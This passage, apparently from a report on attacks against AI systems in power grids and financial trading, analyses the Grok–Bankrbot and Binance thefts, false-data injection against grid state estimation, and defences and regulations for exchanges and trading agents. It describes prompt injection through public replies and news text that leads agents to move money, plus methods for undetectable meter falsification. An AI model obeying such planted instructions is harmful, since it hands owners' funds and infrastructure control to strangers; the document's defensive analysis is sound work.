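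If that is right, the agent followed instructions sent through its owner's controls, and an ordinary program with the same permissions would also have sent the money. The theft would then belong in the same category as password theft, not attacks that deceive a model. The maintainer had a reason to prefer this explanation, because a stolen login is easier to fix than an agent that strangers can persuade to give away money. Outsiders can't verify the explanation without the dashboard's logs.

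A harmless exchange that same month foreshadowed the Grok theft. A user asked Grok to suggest a name for a new token, and Bankrbot created the token, DRB, from the reply. Anyone who followed the exchange could see that a sentence from Grok was enough to make Bankrbot act.

### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. This is by far the largest loss in this section. The theft involved an AI tool, but on present evidence no trading model was deceived. The FBI blames a North Korean group, and North Korea denies it.

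Binance published an initial report on 3 November. According to a Reuters account of the report in The Straits Times, *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026), the attack began in June, when an engineer on the team that develops Binance's wallets downloaded a tampered tool. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned who worked on the wallets.

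In September they approached a second engineer, who was looking for a new job, and arranged interviews with a fake company. The engineer downloaded a coding exercise containing malware. On 20 October, the attackers used this engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of the computers of two wallet developers, including the one from June.

The theft came nine days later. The attackers worked from one developer's computer with credentials stolen from the other developer, and ran a script that made Binance's signing service approve the transfers. They took 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP in the first four minutes, and the last transfer came nearly four hours after the first. About $2.85 billion of the stolen assets had been frozen or intercepted by early November.

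The signing service approved the transfers because they came with valid credentials. No published account describes it estimating whether a transfer looked sensible, so there was apparently no prediction for the attackers to distort. They also didn't need to move a price or mislead another trader.

### How much did the AI tool matter?

News reports differ widely on what the AI tool did. Constantin (2026) writes in the opening sentence of *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* that the hackers used the tool to take control of the exchange's wallets. According to the timeline later in the same article, the tool helped them reach two developers' computers, and they did the rest with stolen credentials and a script.

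*It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding* (Landymore, 2026) also puts AI at the centre of the theft, by blaming vibe coding, which means having an AI write software from plain-language requests. In June, the engineer was trying to install an AI coding tool, clicked on a malicious advertisement, and got a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program that developers use to install other software. But Homebrew installs thousands of tools that have nothing to do with AI, and the same trap would have caught someone looking for any of them. Binance also dealt with that infection months before the theft, and its lasting effect was that the attackers learned whom to target.

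Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, takes nearly the opposite view in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. Segal thinks the only new thing about the attack was the use of the victim's own AI tool. The poisoned installer, false recruiter, malicious file, reused credentials and overly broad permission were familiar methods, and "none of it required a model". Cybore sells a system for spotting suspicious activity in video calls, so Segal has a commercial interest in the fake interview, but the published timeline supports this reading.

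How the attackers used the tool on 20 October is still unexplained. Onchain Diary's *Binance Hack*, a blog's detailed account of the report, points out that Binance describes the result but not the method. At least three explanations fit:

- The attackers used prompt injection to make the tool run forbidden commands. A machine would then have been deceived.
- The tool could already reach other engineers' computers, and the attackers used it under the second engineer's login. It would then have worked as designed for the wrong person.
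- The attackers asked the tool where to find credentials or how the systems were connected, as they might have searched an internal website.

The second and third seem more likely because the attackers already controlled an engineer's computer and may not have needed to trick anything. That is a guess, and Binance's logs could prove it wrong. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, from the morning after the theft, doesn't mention an AI tool, but the company was only hours into its investigation and promised a full technical account later.

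It is also unclear whether the attackers could have carried out the theft without the tool. They had been inside one engineer's computer for weeks and might have found another way to reach the wallet developers. Removing the tool would have stopped the theft if it was the only link between those computers, but might have delayed it by only a few days if the tool just saved time.

For now, the Binance theft is best classified as a conventional intrusion in which the attackers used an AI tool. Counting it as a loss from manipulated AI would distort any total, because the $6.3 billion loss is more than 30,000 times the highest estimate for the Grok theft.

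Binance offers a service in which false text could mislead a trading agent. Since August 2026, its Agent OS has let customers connect agents such as ChatGPT and Claude to their accounts to trade for them. The service has no built-in limit on losses and leaves customers to cap what each agent can spend, according to OECD's *Binance Launches Agent OS Allowing AI Agents to Trade Without Built-In Loss Limits* (2026). No report connects this service with the October theft.

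## Defences for grid operators

Strong passwords and two-factor authentication would have made the Polish substations much harder to break into, and they also help keep intruders away from a machine-learning model's inputs. Other defences matter when an attacker gets in anyway or when the data comes from outside the utility, but researchers have tested most of these defences only in simulations.

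### Protecting a few meters

An undetectable attack on state estimation has to change several readings together, so an operator can block it by making some of them impossible to falsify. *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* shows that protecting a set of basic measurements, which are just enough readings to calculate every angle, is necessary and sufficient. Because the protected readings determine every angle, any false angle contradicts at least one of them.

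The three-bus loop has two unknown angles, so it needs two protected meters. The true flows are again 40 MW on line 1–2, 50 MW on line 1–3 and 10 MW on line 2–3.

| Protected flow meters | Example of an undetectable attack that remains |
|---|---|
| 1–2 only | Report 40 MW on 1–3 and 0 MW on 2–3 |
| 1–3 only | Report 30 MW on 1–2 and 20 MW on 2–3 |
| 2–3 only | Report 30 MW on 1–2 and 40 MW on 1–3 |
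| Any two | None |

Adding a power meter at each bus would bring the total to six, but protecting two meters would still be enough. According to *Graph-Theoretic Framework for Unified Analysis of Observability and Data Injection Attacks* (2018), the number of protected meters needed is always one less than the number of buses, however many meters there are. The 118-bus test network therefore needs 117 of its 490 meters protected.

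Bi and Zhang (2013), in *Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks*, point out that a large grid could need several hundred. Protecting a meter can mean guards, video monitoring or tamper-proof communications, so they also worked out how to protect only the most important angles. Let $P$ be the protected meters and $D$ the angles the operator wants to secure. No undetectable attack can alter those angles if and only if

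$$\operatorname{rank}(H_P) = \operatorname{rank}(H_{P,\,\text{not }D}) + |D|$$

$H_P$ contains the rows of $H$ for the protected meters, and $H_{P,\,\text{not }D}$ is the same matrix without the columns for the angles in $D$. The rank of a matrix is the number of its rows that are linearly independent.

In the loop, protecting the meter on line 1–2 secures the angle at bus 2. The meter's row, $(-1, 0)$, has rank 1, which drops to 0 when the column for bus 2 is removed. Protecting the meter on line 2–3 secures neither angle, because an attacker can shift both by the same amount without changing the flow on that line.

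Bi and Zhang warn that an operator who protects meters in random order may leave many voltage angles exposed during a long installation. Finding the cheapest set of meters to protect for a chosen group of angles can take days on a 300-bus network, but their approximate method takes seconds and gives nearly the same result.

Meter protection doesn't stop small errors that look like noise. With two meters in the loop protected, an attacker can still change the third meter's reading by 3 MW with little risk of an alarm, which moves the estimated flow on that line by 2 MW. The proof also assumes that protected readings reach the state estimator unaltered. Encryption doesn't help if an intruder controls the device that sends the reading or the computer that stores it.

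### Changing line settings

An attacker also has to know the network to stay undetected, so the operator can defend against attacks by changing the network. Some transmission lines have devices that adjust the lines' reactance, usually to steer power or reduce losses. In moving target defence, the operator uses these devices to make an attacker's model of the network wrong.

Suppose the operator secretly raises the reactance of line 2–3 from 1 to 1.2. The flows must now satisfy a different rule:

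$$\text{flow}_{12} + 1.2 \times \text{flow}_{23} = \text{flow}_{13}$$

An attacker who still uses the old rule lowers the reading for line 1–2 by 10 MW and raises the one for line 2–3 by 10 MW. These changes used to cancel out but now leave a 2 MW mismatch. The table uses the same meter errors and false-alarm rate as before. *Robust Moving Target Defence Against False Data Injection Attacks in Power Grids* (2021) gives 20% to 50% as the typical limit on such changes.

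| Change in reactance of line 2–3 | Chance of an alarm, 10 MW attack | Chance of an alarm, 30 MW attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5% |
| 20% | 8% | 37% |
| 50% | 23% | 95% |

Some attacks escape detection completely. For example, if the attacker lowers the readings for lines 1–2 and 1–3 by 10 MW each, the changes cancel out regardless of the reactance of line 2–3. *Survey of Moving Target Defense in Power Grids* (Lakshminarayana, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that catching every attack based on the old settings requires at least twice as many lines, and twice as many meters, as unknown angles. The three-line loop would need four lines. Most real grids don't meet this requirement either, so they can get only partial protection.

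Which lines the operator changes also matters. *From Cycle Space to Cycle Manifold* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) proves that in the linear model, with a flow meter on every line, the residual test depends only on the network's loops and on the relative reactances of the lines in them. Changing a line that belongs to no loop therefore has no effect on the test, and neither does raising all three reactances in the example by 20%. *Multi-stage Moving Target Defense* (2022) cites a 48-bus system with devices on 5 of its 65 lines, where the defence could detect only 10.6% of attacks.

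Operators normally set these devices to keep costs down, so moving them for security makes electricity more expensive. Lakshminarayana and Yau (2018), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Moving-Target Defense in Power Grids*, found that random changes to their settings can't guarantee detection and that effective changes may have a significant cost. Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Diversifying Moving Target Defense Against Adaptive Attacks Through Factorized Diffusion*, compared several ways to choose the settings on a simulated 118-bus grid with devices on a fifth of its lines. Here are three of those methods, all with a false-alarm rate of 5%.

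| Method of choosing settings | Extra generation cost per hour | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|
| Optimisation that balances cost and detection | $5,300 | 95.7% |
| Faster optimisation based on data | $15,700 | 93.2% |
| Xiao and Weng's generative model | $1,700 | 98.5% |

Even the cheapest would cost about $15 million a year if the operator used it every hour. The detection rates also apply to fairly large attacks, which shifted each voltage or angle by at least a tenth of its normal range. The loop example suggests that smaller attacks would be much harder to detect.

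An attacker can learn the new settings by watching the meter readings. Lakshminarayana and colleagues cite an estimate that changing the settings every few hours is enough to prevent this. But if the software picks the same settings whenever demand is similar, the attacker gets repeated chances to learn them. Xiao and Weng's model therefore generates several plans for the operator to choose from. Having several plans also helps when some of the devices are in use for their ordinary work.

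### Defences against an attacker who adapts

A defence can do very well in a test if the attacker doesn't know about it. *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* compares ways to protect a neural network used to detect false meter readings. One replaces the single network with a pool of ten that vote, and the operator renews the pool regularly. The table gives results for a simulated 14-bus grid.

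| Defence | What the attacker knows | Attacks detected | Increase in generation cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training and other fixed defences | The current detector | 0% | None |
| Pool of ten detectors | The original detector | 94% | None |
| Large changes to line settings | The old settings | Over 99% | 1.6% |
| Smaller changes plus a pool of ten detectors | The old settings and detector | Over 99% | 0.1% |

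The combination is much cheaper than large line changes alone, but the comparison with fixed defences is uneven because the fixed defences were tested against an attacker who kept adjusting to the current detector, while the moving defences faced one whose knowledge was out of date. An attacker who obtained the new settings and all ten detectors could design an attack against them together. The 99% figure therefore describes how well the defence works while the settings and detectors remain secret.

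False alarms are a more everyday problem. If an operator checks the readings once a minute with a false-alarm rate of 5%, the detector produces 72 false alarms a day, or about 26,000 a year. A single ten-minute attack that year would add ten real alarms if the detector caught all of it. Dispatchers would probably stop paying attention to the alarms long before the year ended. Even a rate of 0.1% would produce more than one false alarm a day.

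Changing line settings can help operators tell real alarms from false ones. In a scheme that Lakshminarayana and colleagues describe, a learned detector monitors the readings all the time, and the operator changes the line settings only when the detector raises an alarm. Genuine readings will fit the changed network, but false ones built for the old network may not. This greatly reduces false alarms and avoids the cost of constant changes. The scheme can't help with an attack that the detector misses.

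### Checking the inputs of other models

The residual test can also screen the readings that go into a learned model. This adds almost no work, since the operator already runs the test. It stopped image-style changes in Islam and Shihavuddin's simulations, but false readings that obey the power-flow equations still pass the test.

The operator can catch some false readings by comparing new readings with recent demand and flagging sudden changes. But a large factory that shuts down suddenly would look the same, so the software should send flagged readings to a dispatcher to check rather than discard them.

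A similar check could protect wind forecasts. An operator could put the same wind data through a simple formula based on the turbines' power curve and compare the result with the learned model's forecast. In the attack on the German national model, the changes to the wind speeds were so small that the formula would still have given a roughly correct answer, so a large gap between the two would have been a good reason to distrust the model. The check would not help against larger changes to the wind data, which would make the formula's result wrong too.

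### Several forecasts instead of one

Buying forecasts from several suppliers limits the damage an attacker can do by corrupting one forecast. Suppose three suppliers predict evening demand of 39.7, 40.0 and 40.4 GW, and an attacker lowers the last figure to 37.4 GW. The average falls by 1 GW, but the median falls only from 40.0 to 39.7 GW. If the other two forecasts are uncorrupted, the median stays between them.

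Taking the median of several suppliers' forecasts works only if the suppliers are independent. Three companies that start from the same weather model can all repeat the same error, and a corrupted satellite could affect every service that uses its data. The median may also be less accurate on ordinary days than the best single forecast.

An operator can also have a person review any update that changes the forecast by more than, say, 0.5 GW. An attacker who needs an error of 1.2 GW to exhaust the reserve would then have to spread it over at least three updates to avoid review. Each update gives the operator another chance to notice that the forecast doesn't match measured demand. Automatically rejecting large changes would be dangerous, because a cold front can change the forecast just as much.

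These safeguards require subscriptions and staff time, which are probably cheap compared with holding more reserve. Their success rate against the attacks described earlier has not been measured, because the main simulations left out competing forecasts and human review. In tests, adversarial training greatly reduced the damage to the German wind model, but it made forecasts somewhat worse on ordinary days.

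### Going back to conventional methods

An operator that stops trusting a model needs another way to run the grid. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies from seven countries, including the US, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* on 3 December 2025. The guidance covers AI in systems that control physical equipment. It advises operators to keep a way to return to conventional automation or manual control, and to decide in advance how badly a model must perform before they switch.

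The guidance also advises limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved. It says large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". Staff should learn to check a model's output against other sources, such as a separate temperature or voltage sensor, or their own senses.

Keeping a fallback costs money because the operator has to maintain the old system and train people to use it. CISA warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. It also warns that problems with a model in direct control can escalate before anyone notices, so a person is little help with a decision that takes a fraction of a second.

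A fallback that uses the same false data will make the same mistake. In the earlier three-bus loop example, a fixed rule would have opened line 2–3 just as the learned controller did. The best fallback therefore uses different data as well as a different method. An attacker might also set off alarms to make the operator switch from a good model to a less accurate fallback.

### What the rules require

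The December 2025 guidance is voluntary. It recommends that operators include adversarial inputs and poisoned data in their threat models and carry out regular "red teaming", in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. It also recommends logging a model's inputs and outputs, which would give investigators some of the evidence they have lacked after past attacks.

NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection standards bind the larger power plants, transmission systems and control centres in the United States, where regulators can impose fines of more than $1 million per violation per day. The standards require access controls, security monitoring and regular vulnerability assessments, but have no separate rules for AI. The assessments cover weaknesses in computers and networks, but not inputs that would distort a forecast.

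One of these standards, CIP-012, requires operators to protect real-time data sent between control centres from unauthorised changes. It doesn't cover the link from a substation's meters to the control centre, where an attacker could also falsify readings. NERC has also published papers on AI, including a 2024 white paper on using AI in real-time operations, but these are not binding.

The European Union's AI Act classes AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in the management and operation of electricity supply. Suppliers of such systems will have to test them, design them so that people can oversee them, and protect them against attacks, including poisoned training data and adversarial inputs where appropriate. Utilities that use the systems will have to monitor how they work, keep their logs for at least six months and assign trained people to oversee them.

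These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027. Most systems already in use by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly.

The Act's introductory text also describes "safety component" narrowly, as a component that directly protects infrastructure, people or property but isn't necessary for the system to function. It excludes components used only for cybersecurity. A learned fault detector that can trip a breaker would probably qualify, but a day-ahead demand forecast probably would not. A neural network used only to detect false meter readings appears to be excluded.

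| Document | Binding on operators? | Adversarial testing |
|---|---|---|
| CISA guidance | No | Recommends it |
| NERC's protection standards | Yes, for the facilities they cover | Do not require it for AI models |
| NERC's papers on AI | No | Cannot require it |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Yes, from 2 December 2027 | Require testing and protection, but do not name adversarial testing |

The AI Act explicitly requires companies that develop the most powerful general-purpose models to test them adversarially, but a developer could meet this requirement without testing how its model responds to false grid data.

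## Defences for exchanges and trading firms

Preventing attackers from deceiving a trading model is mostly up to the firm that runs it, because an exchange can't know why the model placed an order. The firm can check what its model reads, although it can't control other traders' orders. Exchanges can limit the damage from an attack by stopping trading when a price moves too far, and they can catch some attackers afterwards.

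### Trading halts and price bands

US exchanges stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, stop it again at 13%, and close for the day at 20%. Individual shares also have price bands, which for most large companies prevent trades more than 5% above or below the average price of the past five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. EU exchanges choose their own thresholds, but *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* requires them to have some way of managing volatility.

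Suppose a false report of a chief executive's arrest would push a $200 share down to $170 before the company denied it. A 5% price band would stop the fall at $190. A trading agent that sells 80 shares there and buys them back at $200 loses $800, compared with $2,400 if it had sold at $170. The band cuts the loss by two-thirds but does not stop the agent from trading on the false report.

Most of the attacks described earlier would not trigger a halt. The 2013 White House hoax moved the S&P 500 by 0.9%, far short of the 7% fall that triggers a market-wide halt. Market-wide halts apply only to falls, so they would not have stopped the rise after the false tariff story in 2025. In the spoofing example, the attacker gained one cent on a $10 share, whose price band allows moves of about 50 cents either way.

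A pause helps most if the false report is corrected before trading resumes. The Associated Press denied the White House story within minutes, but the fire department didn't deny the Pentagon explosion until 18 minutes after the market's low point. A five-minute pause would have ended before that denial.

Trading halts have had mixed results in real crises. Market-wide halts stopped US trading four times in March 2020, and the market reopened in an orderly way after each one, though nobody can say how far prices would have fallen without them. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges paused trading in individual shares and funds nearly 1,300 times. Many of these pauses were in funds that hold baskets of shares, and they made it harder for traders to value related funds.

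China had a worse experience in January 2016, when it introduced a 15-minute halt after a 5% fall and a closure for the rest of the day after 7%. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days, and regulators then suspended the system. Many observers blamed traders who rushed to sell for fear that a halt would trap them. An attacker could exploit the same fear with a false story, which would only need to push prices close to the threshold.

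### Limits on orders that never trade

Spoofers cancel most of their orders, so an exchange can limit how many orders a member sends for each completed trade. EU rules define this order-to-trade ratio as the number of orders divided by the number of trades, minus one.

The ratio of orders to trades is a poor test for spoofing. The trader whom Finanstilsynet fined sent only about 19 orders per trade on the morning of 12 August 2024, well below the threshold of 70 above which the Oslo exchange began charging members a fee in 2012. Exchanges also calculate the ratio for a whole member firm, which mixes one client's orders with everyone else's.

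An honest market maker can easily have a higher ratio. If it updates both quotes 100 times between trades, it sends 200 orders for each trade. A limit strict enough to stop spoofers would make market makers update less often, and they would probably quote worse prices to protect themselves. A manipulator who leaves one large order in place, as in the simulated markets of Wang and colleagues, hardly affects the ratio.

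These limits work better against floods of messages. EU exchanges must also cap the number of orders each member sends per second and be able to cancel a member's orders, according to the legal information service Better Regulation. These measures help keep the exchange running, but they are less useful against a few well-chosen false orders, which don't threaten its capacity.

### Surveillance for spoofing

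Surveillance software looks for specific patterns, such as large orders on one side of the order book that disappear just after a small trade on the other. Alarms for other patterns at the Oslo exchange flagged two people's trades against Timber Hill's program, although the Supreme Court later cleared both traders. One suspicious cancellation proves little, so investigators usually need many. Finanstilsynet's case against the trader it fined for misleading orders covered 46 days.

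Repetition is needed partly for statistical reasons. If honest traders' large orders fill 1% of the time, the chance that $n$ such orders all go unfilled is $0.99^n$, which is 90% for ten orders and doesn't fall below 5% until about 300. Michael Coscia, whose large orders filled 0.08% of the time, placed far more than 300. The timing of cancellations can reveal a spoofer sooner, but someone who attacks a learned model a few times and stops may still look like an ordinary trader who changed their mind.

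Surveillance also detects manipulation too late to prevent the victim's losses. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), the main EU rulebook for firms that trade by algorithm, requires firms to monitor their own and their clients' trading for manipulation. Their systems must be able to produce alerts by the start of the next trading day, or by the end of that day if the process is partly manual. A model that reacts to the order book can lose money within seconds. The main benefit of surveillance is deterrence, which works only on attackers who expect to be identified.

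### Limits on a firm's own orders

The same regulation requires firms to check every order before it reaches an exchange. They must block orders priced outside set limits, unusually large orders and excessive numbers of messages. After a trading strategy has repeated a set number of times, it must shut down until a staff member turns it back on. Firms must also be able to cancel all their unfilled orders at once, and their monitoring systems must raise alerts within five seconds.

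ESMA (2026), the EU's markets regulator, distinguishes hard blocks, which a trader can't override, from soft blocks, which only warn the trader. On 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London who meant to sell $58 million of shares mistakenly entered an order for $444 billion. Hard blocks stopped $255 billion of it, but the trader dismissed the soft-block warnings about the rest, and an algorithm sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order. Stockholm's main share index briefly fell by about 8%, and British regulators later fined Citigroup £61.6 million.

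Limits like these catch orders that look abnormal. But if an agent spends $16,000 of its $20,000 on 80 shares because of a false takeover report, no check on the order alone can detect that the report was false, because the order is normal, at the market price and within the agent's budget.

Repetition limits are more useful against attacks like the one on Timber Hill. In the worked example, a trader made one large purchase and five small ones, then sold everything back to the program at a higher price. If the program had shut down after six trades, the trader would have been left with 2,500 shares and no program to sell them to. But the same limit would also stop a market maker from trading during a genuine rush of buyers.

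Some ordinary checks also help defend against attacks on data. The regulation requires firms to compare their own records with those of exchanges and brokers, in real time where possible, which should expose false records of holdings like those in the *TradeTrap* experiment. ESMA expects even firms that trade without algorithms to have warnings about old data, where relevant. These warnings would help against an attacker who delays a price feed instead of changing the prices in it.

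A firm can also cap how quickly an agent changes its position. Suppose the misled agent can buy at most $4,000 of a stock every half hour. If the company denies the takeover after 20 minutes and the stock falls 10%, the agent loses $400 instead of $1,600. If the report is true and the stock rises 10%, the cap costs the agent $1,200 in missed profit. The cap is therefore like insurance, and is worth most to a firm that can't afford the largest loss.

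### Checking a story before trading on it

A firm can check whether a story comes from the claimed publisher, or wait until a second source reports it. These checks would have had different results for the false stories of 2013, 2023 and 2025.

| False story | Check of the publisher's identity | Wait for a second source |
|---|---|---|
| White House explosions, 2013 | Fails, because hackers used the Associated Press's real account | Works, if the second source did its own reporting |
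| Pentagon explosion, 2023 | Works against the account that imitated Bloomberg | Works, if the agent ignores repeated posts |
| Tariff pause, 2025 | Works against the posts on X, but not the Reuters headline | Fails, because Reuters relied on CNBC |

The second source needs its own evidence. Software could look for phrases such as "according to CNBC" and count both reports as one source, but journalists don't always say where they got a story.

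Waiting also costs money when the story is true. Let $p$ be the share of stories that are false, $L$ the loss from acting on a false one, and $C$ the profit given up by waiting on a true one. Waiting pays on average if

$$p > \frac{C}{C+L}$$

Suppose trading on a false story loses 5% of the trade's value. A fast trading firm that waits a minute for confirmation might give up 4% when the story is true, so waiting would be worthwhile only if more than 44% of stories were false, and few news feeds are that unreliable. A private investor's agent usually trades after most of the price move, so waiting might cost it only 0.5%, which lowers the threshold to 9%. If waiting costs 0.05%, the threshold is about 1%.

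This is encouraging, because retail agents that read social media are also among the easiest targets to reach. A fast firm can compromise by trading a small amount immediately and the rest after confirmation, or it could require confirmation only for claims that would justify a very large trade, such as claims of an arrest or a takeover.

### Cleaning text and separating powers

The filter that Rizvani and colleagues tested converted look-alike letters in less than a tenth of a second, so even a fast trader can use it. The simplest version could garble genuine names written in other alphabets, so a safer rule would flag words that mix alphabets. Hidden phrases need a different check, because web pages can conceal text in ways such as making it invisible or shrinking it to nothing. Reading only the text that the page displays to a person would exclude most hidden phrases.

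Cleaning text doesn't help if the attacker changes how ordinary data looks. Ren and colleagues describe an experiment in which a rival shifted a language model's pricing by changing how market data was presented, without altering any numbers. A firm could extract the numbers and always give them to the model in the same format.

Firms can use separate programs to read text and to make trades, so that an instruction planted in a news story or post, such as one to send money to a stranger, is not carried out. A model reads the text but can return only a score from −1 to 1 for each stock. The program that decides what to trade receives the score and never sees the original text, so the instruction cannot reach it.

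In the Grok theft, Bankrbot treated a public reply as an order from the wallet's owner. Keeping orders separate from public replies would have meant accepting them only through a channel that strangers couldn't write to. A broker can also let an agent trade but not withdraw money, or allow withdrawals only to accounts the customer has approved in advance.

This doesn't protect against fabricated news. The reading model may work as intended and give the fake arrest report a score of −0.9, and the trading program will sell. An attacker who can't withdraw the agent's money can also still make the agent lose it through bad trades.

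### Human approval and records

A person can review trades above a certain size, but the threshold has to apply to the combined value of an agent's orders. If an agent can spend $5,000 without approval, an attacker could get it to place four orders of $4,000, putting $16,000 into the attacker's stock without review. Similarly, when software splits up a large order, ESMA expects firms to apply their limits to the whole order as well as to each piece.

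A reviewer can click an approval button in seconds, but investigating the story takes minutes. Human approval therefore works best for payments and unusual trades, which are rare enough for reviewers to check carefully. Reviewers can also believe false stories, as the journalists at CNBC did, so they should see the agent's sources as well as its recommendation.

Records can help a firm stop an attack that is already under way, though they don't prevent one. Ren and colleagues describe a fictional agent that reads a false headline about Nvidia on day 1 and stores the belief that the company's outlook is good. The belief leads the agent to buy 3,000 shares in two purchases before a loss on day 9 prompts a review. To find both purchases, the reviewer needs records of when the belief entered the agent's memory and which decisions used it. The firm would also have to delete the belief, or the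 agent might buy again.

The agent's own explanation is weak evidence, so Ren and colleagues recommend recording the inputs with their arrival times, the model version, messages between agents, any human approval and the broker's statement. A reviewer can also rerun the decision with and without the suspicious headline, and should do so several times because language models don't always give the same answer to the same input. Finding the cause in a team of agents is harder. On one benchmark the survey cites, the best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of failed runs but the decisive step in only 14.2%.

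The delays in this table are rough estimates, except for text cleaning.

| Defence | Attack it answers best | What still gets through | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on single orders | Attacks that cause huge or badly priced orders | Normal orders placed for false reasons | Well under a second |
| Repetition limits | Repeated trades against a predictable program | A single profitable trade | None until the limit is reached |
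| Caps on position changes | Any attack the firm discovers in time | The first part of the trade | Minutes to hours for a full position |
| Second source | Fabricated news | False stories that other outlets repeat | Seconds to half an hour |
| Text cleaning | Look-alike letters and hidden phrases | False statements in plain sight | Under 0.1 seconds |
| Separate reading and payment | Prompt injection aimed at money | False facts that lead to bad trades | Up to a few seconds |
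| Human approval | Large trades and transfers | Stories that also convince people | Seconds to minutes |
| Records of inputs | Repeat attacks and corrupted memory | The original attack | Almost none |

None of these defences works very well against false orders in the order book. A firm can give less weight to orders far from the best price, or ignore orders until they have lasted a second or two. But a model that waits two seconds is no use for predicting what happens in the next second, and a patient spoofer can leave an order in place for longer.

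### What the rules require

In the United States, brokers with direct access to an exchange must follow the market access rule, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010. *Risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access* (Federal Register, 2010) requires them to have controls reasonably designed to block orders that exceed set credit or capital limits or appear to be mistakes. The SEC first enforced the rule against Knight Capital, which lost about $460 million in 45 minutes in August 2012 when its faulty software sent millions of unintended orders.

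The rule matters for retail agents because it covers orders from a broker's customers, but it requires the broker to check the order, not the news that prompted it. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a guide from the body that oversees US brokers, reports that some firms weakened even these basic controls by setting unreasonable limits, exempting certain types of order or failing to review trades for manipulation.

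The EU regulation comes closer to addressing false data. Firms must simulate cyberattacks every year and plan for the loss or alteration of critical data. They must also test that an algorithm doesn't behave in unintended ways and that their systems can handle twice the highest number of messages from the past six months. A price-prediction model could pass all of these tests and still make a wrong prediction because of one false order.

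ESMA's non-binding briefing of February 2026 adds advice on AI. It recommends that firms consider retesting an algorithm after they retrain a model or replace a data feed. It also warns that many small adjustments can add up to a large untested change. A slow poisoning attack might work this way. ESMA wants firms to consider the risks of AI-generated trading signals when they set order limits, and to be able to explain how AI affects an algorithm's decisions.

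These rules still apply when a person approves the order, if software chose its price, size or timing. But software that only alerts a trader to an opportunity doesn't count as algorithmic trading, provided no algorithm handles the order. A firm could therefore avoid the testing requirements by having a language model recommend trades and people enter them by hand, even though false news could mislead the model just as easily. The EU's AI Act doesn't class AI trading as high-risk, according to Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence*, but the EU reviews its list of high-risk uses every year.

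US regulators have mostly applied existing rules to AI agents. FINRA first discussed the risks of these agents in its annual report of December 2025, according to Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). It suggested that firms consider restricting agents' access, tracking their actions and defining guardrails, according to the consultancy iason. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, FINRA executive Ruppert later listed risks such as agents that exceed their authority or make decisions nobody can trace. The list doesn't include outsiders feeding an agent false information, and the article creates no new duties. FINRA again urged brokers to tighten their controls on AI in its next annual report (Almazora, 2026, *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*).

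The SEC has yet to settle its position on AI agents at retail brokers. Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents* reports that Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee asked SEC chairman Paul Atkins to explain the agency's view. The Professions Cloud's *The SEC Says Don't Wait for AI Guidance* (2026) reports that the head of the SEC's investment management division told advisers not to wait for guidance on AI.

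Britain's FCA said in September 2025 that it didn't plan extra rules for AI and would rely on its existing ones. IOSCO, the international organisation of securities regulators, published a consultation report on AI in capital markets in March 2025 that covered malicious uses of AI, data problems and dependence on outside suppliers. IOSCO's reports don't bind firms.

| Rule or document | Binding on firms? | Nearest thing to a test with manipulated inputs |
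|---|---|---|
| EU Regulation 2017/589 | Yes, for algorithmic trading | Yearly simulated cyberattacks and plans for altered data |
| US market access rule | Yes, for brokers with market access | Yearly review of whether the controls work |
| ESMA briefing | No | Advice to retest after retraining or a change of data feed |
| FINRA's comments on agents | No new duties | Suggested guardrails and tracking |

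None of these four explicitly requires a firm to test its model with false orders or fabricated news. Such a test would probably cost many EU firms little, because the regulation already requires them to keep a testing environment separate from live trading. They could add false headlines to a recorded day of news, or false orders to a copy of the order book, without misleading anyone in the real market.
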